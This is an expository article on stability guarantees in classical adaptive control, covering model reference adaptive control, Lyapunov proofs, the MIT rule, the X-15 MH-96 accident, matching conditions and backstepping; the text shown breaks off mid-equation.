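# Stability guarantees and bounded parameter adaptation in classical adaptive control

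## How an adaptive controller works

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own parameters while they run. A conventional controller, such as the cruise control of a car, applies one fixed rule to its measurements. An adaptive controller has a second rule that adjusts the parameters of the first as measurements come in. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the subject to the 1950s, when designers of autopilots for high-performance aircraft wanted controllers that would retune themselves in flight. From the 1960s on, control theorists proved that some of these controllers stay stable. Engineers have since used adaptive controllers on ships, engines, chemical reactors and power plants.

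### Plant, feedback and gain

Take an aircraft rolling about its long axis. The pilot moves the stick, the ailerons (hinged surfaces near the wingtips) deflect, and the aircraft starts to roll. Control engineers call the aircraft the plant: the physical system that they want to control. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines what it does next. For the rolling motion alone one number is enough, the roll rate p. Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from Boeing, writes the motion as

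p' = L_p p + L_δ δ,

where the prime marks a rate of change in time, δ is the aileron angle, L_p describes how strongly the air damps the roll, and L_δ describes how much roll a given aileron angle produces. A gust that rolls the aircraft with no movement of the stick is a disturbance, an influence on the plant that the controller does not choose.

Feedback means computing the input from the measured state. In the simplest case, the autopilot deflects the ailerons against the roll in proportion to the roll rate, and the constant of proportionality is called the gain. If the gain is too low, the effect of a gust lingers, but if it is too high, the aircraft overcorrects and may begin to oscillate because real actuators lag behind their commands. A plant at rest is stable if it stays close to where it was after a small enough push. For a plant with one state and the equation x' = cx, the state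 decays to zero if c is negative and grows exponentially if c is positive.

L_p and L_δ vary with the aircraft's speed and the density of the air, so the same aileron angle produces a stronger roll in fast flight near the ground than in slow flight high up. A fixed gain that suits one condition can make the aircraft's response sluggish or violent in another. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that constant gains may confine an aircraft to a small part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it can fly.

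### Scheduled, robust and adaptive control

The aircraft industry usually handles changing flight conditions with gain scheduling. Engineers design a controller for each of many conditions, and the flight computer looks up the gains in a table as the aircraft moves between them. Dionne (2022) describes manufacturers who set the gains as a function of easily measured quantities such as dynamic pressure, which rises with airspeed and air density, and calls the process extensively proven but slow and costly. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) cites the F-35 fighter, whose control law draws on scheduled linear models, as one of many examples. Gain scheduling requires a fixed relation between what the computer measures and how the plant behaves. Damage to an aileron changes the aircraft's behaviour without changing its speed or height, so the table then supplies the wrong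 gains. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, class gain scheduling as open-loop adaptation because nothing in it checks whether the new gains improved performance.

Robust control uses a single fixed controller. The designer describes the plant by a nominal model and a stated range of uncertainty around it, then looks for one controller that performs acceptably for every plant in that range. This controller needs no time to adjust, but its performance is a compromise and is not guaranteed outside the range. An adaptive controller adjusts its parameters to the plant. It can maintain the same performance over a wider range, but it performs worse while the parameters are adjusting, and the adjustment itself can go wrong.

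Landau and colleagues simulated conventional and robust controllers, with and without adaptation. Their plant had a lightly damped resonance whose natural frequency dropped from 1 to 0.6 radians per second mid-run, plus a faster component that the design model left out, an example of unmodelled dynamics. The conventional controller, designed for the original frequency, performed badly after the change. The robust controller responded a little more slowly at first but stayed acceptable afterwards. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restored its original performance after a transient, except for a residual high-frequency oscillation, which they attributed to the unmodelled component. Filtering the data that drove the adaptation removed the oscillation but slowed the adaptation slightly. When they added the same unfiltered adaptation to the robust controller, the oscillation never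 appeared and the initial peak was lower, but the final performance was no better than the robust design gives on its nominal plant.

Their advice is to do a robust design first and adapt on top of it. Lavretsky reaches the same arrangement by comparing the strengths of the two methods. Adaptive control copes better with uncertain parameters that are constant or change slowly, while robust control copes better with disturbances, fast changes and unmodelled dynamics. The comparison is also a reason for caution about adaptation, because every real plant has disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

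### The loop of model reference adaptive control

Most of the classical stability proofs concern model reference adaptive control, which Whitaker and colleagues proposed in 1958. It consists of the plant, a controller with adjustable parameters, a reference model, and an adaptive law. The reference model is a stable system that the designer chooses and whose response the plant should copy. It usually exists only as a calculation in the control computer. For the rolling aircraft, its output would be the roll rate a pilot would like in response to the stick. The adaptive law is the rule for changing the controller's parameters during operation.

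The command r, such as the position of the stick, goes to both the controller and the reference model. The controller uses r, the measured state and its current parameter values to compute the input u, and the plant responds. Subtracting the model's state from the plant's state gives the tracking error e. The adaptive law continuously uses e and the measured signals to update the parameters. An inner loop of ordinary feedback thus corrects the state, while an outer loop corrects the inner loop's performance. Landau and colleagues add that practical systems often have a supervisor above both loops, which decides whether conditions are suitable for adaptation.

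### An example with one unknown number

The smallest useful case has one state and one unknown parameter. The plant is

x' = ax + u + d,

where x is the state, u the input and d a disturbance. The true value of a is 1, and the designer does not know it. Since a is positive, the plant is unstable by itself: with no input and no disturbance, x grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. (An ordinary aircraft damps its own roll, so there a would be negative. The unstable plant makes it plainer what is at stake.) The reference model is

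xm' = −2xm + 2r.

For a constant command r = 1 the model settles at 1, and from rest it covers about 63% of the distance in half a unit of time. The controller is

u = −k̂x + 2r,

with a single adjustable gain k̂. Putting this u into the plant's equation, with a = 1, gives

x' = (1 − k̂)x + 2r + d.

If k̂ = 3, the equation becomes x' = −2x + 2r + d, which is the reference model's equation with the disturbance added. The tracking error e = x − xm then obeys e' = −2e + d. Without a disturbance, any initial difference between plant and model decays exponentially, whatever the command. The ideal gain is therefore k* = 3, or a + 2 in general. *Adaptive Control*, a lecture course from Lund by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives general formulas for a plant of this form. With these numbers, they yield the same feedback gain of 3 and the same factor of 2 on the command.

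Stabilizing the plant is easier than making it match the model. Any fixed gain above 1 makes the plant stable, but with r = 1 and no disturbance, x comes to rest at 2 with a gain of 2 and at 0.5 with a gain of 5, while the model rests at 1. A gain fixed at 3 would keep the plant stable for any a between −1 and 2, but the resting point would range from 0.5 to 2 depending on a. If a reached 3, the feedback would no longer stabilize the plant.

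The adaptive law for this example is

k̂' = γxe,

where γ is a positive number, the adaptation gain, that sets how fast k̂ moves. Suppose x is positive and larger than xm. Then e is positive too, the product xe is positive, and the gain rises, which strengthens the feedback and pulls x down. If x is negative and lies further from zero than the model's state, both factors are negative and the gain rises again. If x has the same sign as xm but lies closer to zero, the gain falls.

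Suppose k̂ starts at 0, the plant and model start at rest, r = 1 and d = 0. If the gain stayed at 0, then after 0.1 units of time x would be 0.210, compared with 0.181 for the model, and the product xe would be only 0.006. After 0.5 units, x would be 1.30, compared with 0.63 for the model, and the product would be 0.86. The correction is weak while the error is small, but it grows quickly as the unstable plant diverges from the model.

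The same structure carries over to controllers with many parameters, and the literature has a common notation for it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ̂ | the adjustable parameters at their current values | k̂ |
| θ* | the ideal parameter: the constant value at which the plant matches the reference model | k* = 3 |
| θ̃ = θ̂ − θ* | the parameter error | k̂ − 3 |
| φ | the regressor: the vector of measured signals that multiplies the unknown parameters | x |
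| e | the tracking error | x − xm |
| Γ, or γ for a single parameter | the adaptation gain | γ |

In these symbols, the tracking error in the example follows e' = −2e − θ̃φ + d, and the adaptive law is θ̂' = Γφe. Landau and colleagues describe the version for digital computers, in which the new estimate is the old one plus the adaptation gain times a function of the measurements times a function of the error. The sign in the adaptive law depends on how the designer writes the controller. Lavretsky uses +k̂x where the example has −k̂x, so that adaptive law has a minus sign.

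In *Introduction to Adaptive Control*, Zhao (2020) works through a case in which the designer also does not know the strength of the input. The plant is x' = x + 3u, and the model is xm' = −4xm + 4r. The controller u = k̂_x x + k̂_r r adapts two gains, so the regressor now has two entries, x and r. Matching the coefficients gives ideal values of −5/3 for k̂_x and 4/3 for k̂_r.

### Direct and indirect adaptation

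The law k̂' = γxe is direct adaptation because it adjusts the controller's gain without estimating a. In indirect adaptation, an algorithm estimates the plant's parameters by comparing predicted with measured behaviour, and a design formula then turns the estimates into controller parameters. In the example, the algorithm would maintain an estimate â and set k̂ = â + 2 at every moment. This formula uses â as if it were the true value of a, which engineers call certainty equivalence.

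For a plant this simple, direct and indirect adaptive control are nearly the same. Without the disturbance, the equation x' = ax + u can be rewritten as x' = −2x + k*x + u, so estimating the unknown k* gives the controller's gain directly. Landau and colleagues make this point with a discrete-time plant, and observe that several well-known schemes first presented as indirect in fact estimate the controller's parameters.

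The choice matters more when the strength of the input, b, is also unknown. The indirect formula in the example becomes k̂ = (â + 2)/b̂, and the gain becomes infinite if the estimate b̂ passes through zero on its way to the true value. Lavretsky therefore requires protection to keep b̂ away from zero. The direct law does not divide by an estimate, but its designer must know the sign of b, because with the wrong sign every correction would push the gain in the wrong direction.

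Lavretsky also holds that indirect schemes depend on the estimates converging to the true values, and so are unreliable when the commands vary too little to reveal those values. This looks too strong as a general rule, because the same slides include a proof that a first-order controller computed from plant estimates tracks the model without such convergence. Landau and colleagues say more cautiously that substituting estimates for true values is no evidence that a scheme will work, and that each scheme needs its own analysis. Indirect schemes do let the designer combine many kinds of estimator with many kinds of controller. Direct adaptation can be used only when some controller of the chosen form can make the plant match the model, which rules out many plants.

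### Boundedness and assumptions

A linear plant with an adaptive controller is a nonlinear system, because k̂ and x change together and the input contains their product. Stability tests for linear systems therefore do not apply. In the example, any fixed gain above 1 gives a stable loop, and the adaptive law raises the gain when x grows large. These two facts do not prove that the adaptive loop is stable, since the first assumes a constant gain.

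In early work, Whitaker's group adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error, a method later called the MIT rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov recall that this rule can make the loop unstable, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Bernhardsson and Åström call these years "the brave period", when engineers built and flew systems without analysis, with some disasters in flight tests. According to Lavretsky, interest in the field fell after a test aircraft crashed. Theorists responded by putting stability analysis first, choosing the adaptive law so that an energy-like function of the errors could not increase. The law k̂' = γxe comes from that method. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the resulting priorities as bounded behaviour first and accurate parameter learning second.

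Such a proof leaves two questions open. One is what keeps the parameters bounded. The law in the example changes k̂ whenever x and e are both nonzero, whatever the cause of the error. If r is held at 1, k̂ starts at its ideal value of 3, and a small constant disturbance d acts on the plant, the tracking error moves towards d/2. When d is positive, the law raises k̂ even though it was already correct. No term in the law pulls k̂ back towards 3 or limits how large it can grow.

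The proof also depends on assumptions about the plant. The example assumes that a is constant, that the sensor reports x exactly and without delay, that the input acts without lag and with known strength, and that some gain makes the plant match the model perfectly. Landau and colleagues make a version of the last assumption the fundamental hypothesis of adaptive control: for every possible value of the plant's parameters, some setting of a controller with fixed structure must achieve the specified performance. The adaptive law only searches for that setting, so it cannot succeed if the controller's structure does not allow one.

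## The Lyapunov proof of stability

### The MIT rule

Whitaker's MIT rule, which moves each parameter so as to lower the squared tracking error, is a form of gradient descent. Annaswamy and Fradkov give it in a form equivalent to

θ̂' = −γ e ∂e/∂θ̂.

The derivative ∂e/∂θ̂ measures how much the error would differ if the parameter had been slightly larger. In the running example, the designer cannot compute it exactly, because k̂ affects x through the plant's dynamics, which contain the unknown a. Designers usually use the reference model's dynamics instead. The derivative then becomes −w, where w is a lagged copy of x that follows w' = −2w + x, and the MIT rule becomes k̂' = γwe. The law k̂' = γxe differs only in using x instead of w.

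Gradient descent works when each adjustment has taken effect before the next one depends on it. In a control loop the error responds late, and the rule keeps pushing in the meantime. A plant with two lags in series is enough to show the danger. Let the plant be y'' + 2y' + y = u, the model ym'' + 2ym' + ym = r, and the controller u = θ̂r, which adapts only the strength of the command. The ideal θ̂ is 1, and the MIT rule is θ̂' = −γ e ym. Once the model has settled at a constant command r, the error follows

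e''' + 2e'' + e' + γr²e = 0,

and the standard stability test for linear equations shows that it dies out only if γr² is below 2. With γ = 1, the loop settles for a command of 1 and oscillates ever more widely for a command of 2. The plant and the rule are the same in both cases.

Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called the MIT rule "heuristically based" and noted that even quite simple systems can become unstable under it for certain inputs. However, Mareels and Ydstie (1989), in *Global stability for an MIT rule based adaptive control*, proved that the rule can stabilize a linear plant, even with bounded disturbances and some unmodelled dynamics, if the adaptation is slow and those dynamics have a small enough effect. In the two-lag plant, how slow the adaptation must be depends on the largest command, so a designer who picked γ by trial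 with small commands would not find out that larger ones could cause instability.

### The loss of an X-15

Engineers in those years also flew other adaptive rules that lacked a stability proof. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried a Honeywell system called the MH-96 on 65 flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised the feedback gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This kept the gain about as high as the aircraft could tolerate at each speed and height, without a table of flight conditions.

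The gain changer measured oscillation in a narrow frequency band. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could add to the signal in that band and drive the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, causing the gain to rise too high. On two flights, this saturation left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967 both faults occurred on one flight. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, reconstruct the flight from its data. About a minute after launch, an electrical disturbance, probably from an experiment in a wing pod, began to lower the gains. The MH-96 armed the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air only when the gain was high, so they were off for most of the ballistic part of the flight. The pilot, Michael Adams, switched to manual rocket control,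 apparently misread a display, and yawed the aircraft until it flew sideways and entered a spin. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the oscillation signal, and all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet. The pitch loop then went unstable, with the tail surfaces swinging back and forth as fast as their actuators could drive them, and the gain did not come down. Those surfaces also controlled roll, so Adams had no effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

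In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr attribute the breakup to structural loads from the oscillation that the adaptive system induced. They list the system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They conclude that the accident began with electrical arcing in experimental equipment that management had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams, and judge that the flight was very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. Thompson and Welsh also do not blame the adaptive concept alone, but they say the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such real-life complications.

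The MH-96 adjusted its gains with a heuristic that had no stability proof, so the accident is evidence about that heuristic and does not count against adaptive laws that have been proven stable. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky identify the missing stability proof as the deficiency the crash highlighted.

### Lyapunov's method

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. A marble rolling in a bowl may follow a complicated path, but friction only removes energy, so the marble can never climb higher than its initial energy allows. Lyapunov's method is to find a function V that behaves like this energy. V must be zero when all the errors are zero and positive otherwise, and it must grow without limit if any error does. The equations of motion then give its rate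 of change V'. If V' is never positive, V never exceeds its starting value, and every error stays within a fixed limit.

For an adaptive loop, the Lyapunov method accounts for both the tracking error e and the parameter error, whereas the MIT rule uses only e. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the squared error on which the MIT rule is based is a partial Lyapunov function that lacks the parameter term.

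### The proof for the example

Take the running example with d = 0. With k̃ = k̂ − 3, the plant's equation x' = (1 − k̂)x + 2r becomes

x' = −2x + 2r − k̃x.

Subtracting the model's equation xm' = −2xm + 2r leaves the error equation

e' = −2e − k̃x.

The first term shrinks the error. The second is the effect of the wrong gain. For the energy, take

V = e²/2 + k̃²/(2γ).

Differentiating gives V' = ee' + k̃k̃'/γ. The ideal gain is constant, so k̃' = k̂'. Substituting the error equation yields

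V' = −2e² − k̃xe + k̃k̂'/γ = −2e² + k̃(k̂'/γ − xe).

Up to this point the adaptive law is still open. The term −2e² is never positive. The other term could have either sign, and the designer cannot tell which, because k̃ contains the unknown ideal gain. But k̃ multiplies everything in the bracket, and the bracket contains only things the controller can measure or choose. Setting

k̂' = γxe

makes the bracket zero whatever k̃ is, and leaves

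V' = −2e².

The designer never needs the value of V, which depends on the unknown k*, because the law uses only x and e. Bernhardsson and Åström carry out the same derivation for a controller with two adjustable gains, one on the command and one on the output, and two such terms cancel.

In this procedure, the designer derives the adaptation law from the stability proof. Choosing a law first and then looking for a proof is much harder. With the MIT rule k̂' = γwe, for example, the same V gives V' = −2e² + k̃e(w − x), whose last term can have either sign. The loop may still be stable, but a Lyapunov proof would need a different V. Designing from V also shows how to improve the law. *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* (Lindorff and Carroll, 1972) describes how Gilbart and Monopoli altered V to obtain a law with an extra term that responds immediately to the error. In the running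 example, this amounts to adding ηxe, with η positive, to the gain obtained by integrating γxe. Then V' = −2e² − ηx²e², so V falls faster whenever x and e are both nonzero.

Several researchers developed such designs at about the same time. Lindorff and Carroll credit Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first adaptive laws that guaranteed global stability. Parks presented the 1966 paper as an extension of work Butchart and Shackcloth had reported at a symposium in September 1965. He used the method to redesign loops that others had built with the MIT rule. Annaswamy and Fradkov add Grayson (1963) and Monopoli (1967), and note that Yakubovich independently treated the same problem in discrete time.

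### From bounded errors to a vanishing error

Since V' is never positive, V stays at or below its initial value V(0). Both terms of V are nonnegative, so neither can exceed V(0) by itself:

|e| ≤ √(2V(0)) and |k̃| ≤ √(2γV(0)).

Suppose again that the plant and model start at rest, k̂ starts at 0 and r = 1, with γ = 1. Then V(0) = 4.5, so the tracking error never exceeds 3 in magnitude and k̂ stays between 0 and 6. If the command is bounded, the stable reference model keeps xm bounded, so x = e + xm and the input u are also bounded.

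Bounded errors need not shrink. V' is zero whenever e is zero, even if the gain is wrong, so Lyapunov's basic theorem for convergence, which requires V' to be negative everywhere except at zero error, does not apply. The additional argument starts from the total fall in V. Integrating V' = −2e² from time 0 to time T gives

2∫e² dt = V(0) − V(T) ≤ V(0).

The integral of the squared error is therefore finite, however long the controller runs. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) compares this integral with regret, which machine-learning theorists use to evaluate algorithms that learn as data arrive. Regret is the algorithm's accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed parameter. Because the integral is finite, the average loss per unit of time tends to zero.

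A finite integral does not imply that e tends to zero. A function could be zero except for spikes of height 1 at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, with widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Its total area is finite, but it never settles. Such spikes must become steeper and steeper, which a uniformly continuous function cannot do. By Barbalat's lemma, if a function is uniformly continuous and its integral up to time t approaches a finite limit as t grows, the function tends to zero. A uniformly continuous function cannot change by a given amount in an arbitrarily short time, and a bounded rate of change guarantees this.

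Here the function is e². Its rate of change is 2ee', where e' = −2e − k̃x. The bounds on e, k̃ and x therefore bound this rate, and the lemma gives e → 0. The convergence proof depends on first proving that every signal is bounded.

### Several states and parameters

For a plant with several states, e is a column of errors and the error equation becomes

e' = Ae + bθ̃ᵀφ.

The matrix A is that of the stable reference model, b is the known column through which the parameter error acts, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. The designer chooses a symmetric matrix Q for which eᵀQe is positive for every nonzero e, then solves the Lyapunov equation

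AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. As Lindorff and Carroll state, this equation has a unique positive definite solution exactly when A is stable. With V = eᵀPe + θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃, where Γ is also symmetric and positive definite, the rate of change is

V' = −eᵀQe + 2θ̃ᵀ(φ(eᵀPb) + Γ⁻¹θ̂').

The unknown θ̃ again stands outside a bracket of known quantities, and the law

θ̂' = −Γφ(eᵀPb)

makes the bracket zero, so that V' = −eᵀQe. The same argument as before bounds both errors and drives e to zero.

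The minus sign applies when e is defined as plant minus model and the parameter error enters through +b. In the running example, the controller subtracts k̂x, so b = −1. Taking P = 1/2, Q = 2 and Γ = 2γ then again gives k̂' = γxe and V' = −2e². Lindorff and Carroll define the error as model minus plant, which reverses the sign of the law.

The two-lag plant shows what the redesign buys and what it costs. Its error column contains e and e', and with Q equal to the identity matrix the law becomes θ̂' = −γr(e + e')/2. For a constant command the error now follows

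e''' + 2e'' + (1 + γr²/2)e' + (γr²/2)e = 0,

which dies out for every positive γ and every nonzero command. The law needs e', however, and differentiating a measured signal amplifies its noise. Parks showed that a scheme that adapts a single gain can do without such derivatives if the plant's transfer function is positive real, which implies that the output never lags a sinusoidal input by more than a quarter of a cycle. Two lags in series exceed that.

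### The reach of the proof

By the theorem, all signals in the running example stay bounded and the tracking error tends to zero for every initial state, initial gain and positive γ, provided that a is constant, d is zero, the command is bounded, the sensor is exact and the input acts without delay. This holds even if the plant is unstable and the designer does not know by how much.

The gain need not converge to 3. Suppose r = 0, γ = 1, and the model stays at zero. If the plant starts at x = 1 with k̂ = 0, then k̂ converges to about 2.41, because the adaptation law stops changing the gain as x decays to zero.

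The guarantee about the transient is weak. In a numerical solution starting from rest with r = 1 and γ = 1, x climbs to about 2.6 while the model never exceeds 1, and k̂ overshoots to about 3.6 on its way to 3. The error peaks at about 1.75, compared with a bound of 3, and a designer who does not know k* cannot compute that bound without assuming a range for a. The integral implies only that the error spends at most 225 units of time above 0.1 in size, whereas in the numerical solution it stays below 0.1 after about six. A larger γ tightens the bound on e, but it can also make the response more oscillatory. Near the ideal gain with a constant command, the error follows e'' + 2e' + γr²e = 0, so once γr² exceeds 1, raising γ speeds up the oscillation without making it die out any sooner. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same effect for large commands, which worsen the damping even though they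 cannot make the loop unstable.

The theorem also does not cover disturbances, because a nonzero disturbance d adds the term ed to V', and V' can then be positive when the error e is small.

Dydek and colleagues simulated how an adaptive law of this kind might have performed on the X-15. They first gave the simulated aircraft a reconstruction of the MH-96 and cut the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80%. The aircraft departed from its path and entered a spin. A controller with an adaptive law of the form above, plus a term to limit the parameters, completed the same manoeuvre. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. The 80% loss was their assumption about the effect of the electrical disturbance. The replacement also measured more states and included a carefully designed fixed-gain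 controller with integral action, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptive law. Their stability argument allowed for a limit on how far the surfaces could move, but the oscillation that destroyed the aircraft reached the limit on how fast they could move.

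## Linear parameters and the matching condition

In the proof for the running example, the parameter error appears linearly in the error equation, multiplied by a signal the controller measures. The equation takes this form only if the plant satisfies several assumptions, each of which supports a particular line of the proof.

### Linear parameterization

Suppose the plant contains an unknown function f(x) and the controller subtracts an estimate f̂(x) of it. Linear parameterization is the assumption that

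f(x) = θ*ᵀφ(x),

where the designer knows φ but not the constants θ*. The functions in φ can be x², sin x or a product of two states, because only the dependence on θ* has to be linear. The estimate is then θ̂ᵀφ, and the subtraction leaves f̂ − f = θ̃ᵀφ, so the adaptive law can cancel the term in V' that contains θ̃, as before.

Now let the plant be x' = sin(θ*x) + u, with the same reference model as before and the controller u = −2x + 2r − sin(θ̂x). With V = e²/2 + θ̃²/(2γ),

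V' = −2e² − e(sin(θ̂x) − sin(θ*x)) + θ̃θ̂'/γ.

The difference of sines does not contain θ̃ as a factor, so no law built from measured signals cancels it. A natural alternative is to linearize the sine about the current estimate, which gives θ̂' = γex cos(θ̂x). Take θ* = 1, θ̂ = 5 and x = 1. The estimated function is −0.96 and the true one is 0.84, so the controller subtracts too little and e becomes positive. Since cos 5 is also positive, the law raises θ̂, moving it further from 1. V increases as long as e is between 0 and about 1.47. If x stayed near 1, θ̂ would climb towards 1 + 2π, or about 7.28. That estimate gives the correct value at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 it gives −0.48 instead of 0.48.

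The function exp(−θx) is easier to handle. For positive x it always falls as θ rises, so f̂ − f is negative when θ̂ is too high and positive when θ̂ is too low. Boffi and Slotine (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinear Adaptive Control and Prediction*, describe a law for such monotone cases that Tyukin and colleagues published in 2007. It applies when f rises or falls steadily with some known linear combination of the parameters and has a bounded slope. The law moves θ̂ in proportion to f̂ − f, in a direction that depends on whether f rises or falls. The V in the proof contains only the parameter error, and it falls at a rate at least proportional to (f̂ − f)². The controller cannot measure f̂ − f, but this quantity is part of e', so a law with a term proportional to e and an integral term can reproduce its effect without differentiation. Boffi and Slotine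 proved that laws with momentum also work under this condition. The function sin(θx) meets the condition only where |θx| stays below π/2.

Annaswamy and Fradkov summarize another family of laws, for functions that are convex or concave in θ. A convex function such as exp(−θx) never lies below its tangent, so the error of the tangent law always has the same sign. In the loop above, with exp(−θ*x) in place of the sine, that error raises V when e is positive and lowers it when e is negative. A min-max law uses the tangent when e is negative. When e is positive, it uses the slope that minimizes the worst-case remaining error over a range of θ that the designer must know, and adds a control term large enough to offset that error. For x = 1, θ̂ = 1 and a range from 0 to 2, the best slope is the chord's, −0.43, and the extra control is −0.20. A wider range requires a larger extra control term. Boffi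 and Slotine object that such laws may be overly conservative and require an optimization at every time step, although Annaswamy and Fradkov note that closed-form solutions exist in the convex and concave cases.

A change of variable can sometimes make a term linear in the unknown parameter. For example, exp(−θ)x is nonlinear in θ but linear in p = exp(−θ), so the controller can adapt p instead of θ.

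Mechanics often provides good evidence for linear parameterization. The equations of a rigid robot arm are linear in suitable combinations of its masses and moments of inertia, a property Slotine and Li used in their 1987 adaptive robot controller. For an aircraft, an engineer can fit known functions to wind-tunnel measurements of force and moment at different angles, then check the residual. A small residual supports linear parameterization for the angles and speeds tested, but not for a damaged or iced wing.

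### Matched and unmatched uncertainty

For a linear plant x' = Ax + bu and a reference model with matrix Am, the matching condition requires a constant θ* for which

A + bθ*ᵀ = Am.

If no fixed gains satisfy the matching condition, even the best choice θ* leaves a nonzero matrix Δ = A + bθ*ᵀ − Am. This adds Δx to the error equation and 2eᵀPΔx to V'. The adaptive law cannot cancel the added term in V', and the size of that term depends on x, which the proof has not yet shown to be bounded.

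A mass on a spring satisfies the condition. With position x1 and velocity x2,

x1' = x2, x2' = a1x1 + a2x2 + u.

Let the model be xm1' = xm2, xm2' = −xm1 − 2xm2 + r. For any a1 and a2, the controller u = θ̂1x1 + θ̂2x2 + r makes the plant match this model exactly when θ̂1 = −1 − a1 and θ̂2 = −2 − a2. Matching follows from the physics here, because the plant's first equation only defines velocity and so contains no unknown parameter, while the spring and damper forces enter the same equation as the input.

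Now give the running plant an actuator whose position v the controller can move only gradually:

x' = ax + v, v' = u.

Feedback changes only the second equation, so any model that the plant can match must contain the unknown a in its first equation, and the designer cannot write down such a model. The difficulty is not knowing a, since a designer who knew it could stabilize this plant easily. Lopez and Slotine (2019), in *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, generally define uncertainty as matched if it lies in the span of the input matrix, the set of directions in which the inputs push the state. In the actuator example, the uncertainty is one derivative away from the input. They call this extended matching and find it in electric motors and other systems with actuator dynamics.

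Backstepping, which dates from around 1990, recovers a stability proof for this plant by first treating v as if it were the input. Let r = 0. The ideal v would be −k*x with k* = a + 2, so the design aims for −k̂x and defines the miss z = v + k̂x. Then

x' = −2x − k̃x + z,

z' = u + k̂'x + k̂(ax + v).

Take V = x²/2 + z²/2 + k̃²/(2γ) and replace a by k̂ − k̃ − 2. The terms in V' that contain k̃ are k̃(k̂'/γ − x² − k̂xz), so the adaptive law is

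k̂' = γx(x + k̂z).

The remaining terms contain only known quantities. The input

u = −2z − x − k̂'x − k̂((k̂ − 2)x + v)

cancels them and leaves V' = −2x² − 2z². This controller contains k̂' and so compensates for the motion of its own estimate. A certainty-equivalence design would leave that term out.

Ren (2023), in *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems*, describes the plants for which adaptive backstepping works. They are in strict-feedback form, where the equation for each state contains only that state, the earlier ones, and the next state, which acts as a virtual input. The parameters must still be constant and enter linearly through known functions, and each virtual input must act with a known, unchanging sign. Each additional state requires differentiating the previous step's formula, and Ren calls the algebra cumbersome beyond three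 states. Designers can replace those derivatives with filtered signals, but the proof for the early version of this method guarantees only that errors stay bounded, and only when the system starts within a certain region, which the designer can enlarge.

Lopez and Slotine (2020), in *Universal Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, do not require the plant to have a triangular structure. Their method needs a Lyapunov function for every possible value of the parameters. Such functions exist whenever the plant can be stabilized for each value. The controller inserts the current estimate into this function, so the motion of the estimate adds a term to V'. When that term is destabilizing, the method slows the adaptation. In 100 simulations of a three-state plant with random parameters and starting points, every run with adaptation converged, whereas 11% of the runs without it diverged. *Dynamic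 Adaptation Gains for Nonlinear Systems with Unmatched Uncertainties* (2023) refines the method so that only the unmatched parameters need variable adaptation gains. Both methods assume linear parameterization, and finding the family of Lyapunov functions can be hard.

Engineers mostly argue for matching from the layout of the plant, meaning which equations contain forces and which of those forces the actuators can oppose. Tests can refute matching more easily than establish it. If the plant's response to a disturbance has a component that no combination of actuator movements can reproduce, some of the uncertainty may be unmatched.

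### The sign of the input's effect

In the running example the input has strength 1. Suppose the strength is b, so that x' = ax + bu. The parameter error then enters the error equation as −bk̃x. With V = e²/2 + |b|k̃²/(2γ), the law

k̂' = γ sgn(b)xe

cancels the cross-term, where sgn(b) is 1 or −1 according to the sign of b. The law does not contain the size of b, but it does need the sign. With the wrong sign, the two cross-terms add instead of cancelling. For plants with several inputs, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, state a corresponding theorem in which an unknown matrix scales the inputs and must be positive definite.

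A wrong sign has drastic effects in the case r = 0, where the model rests at zero and the law with γ = 1 is k̂' = x². Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, integrate the equations of this loop. For a = 1, x(0) = 1 and k̂(0) = 0 their formula gives

x² = 1 + 2k̂ − bk̂².

If b = 1, the right side would become negative if k̂ exceeded 1 + √2, so k̂ stops at that value, the limit of about 2.41 given earlier. If b = −1, the right side is (1 + k̂)², which puts no limit on k̂. The solution is then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one unit of time. Without control, x would have reached only 2.7 by then.

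The control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilize every linear plant of this kind without knowing the sign, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983. In the form that *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives, the controller is u = N(k)x with k' = x², and N is a function whose average from 0 to k swings to arbitrarily large positive and negative values as k grows. If k starts at zero, then

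x² = x(0)² + 2ak + 2b∫N,

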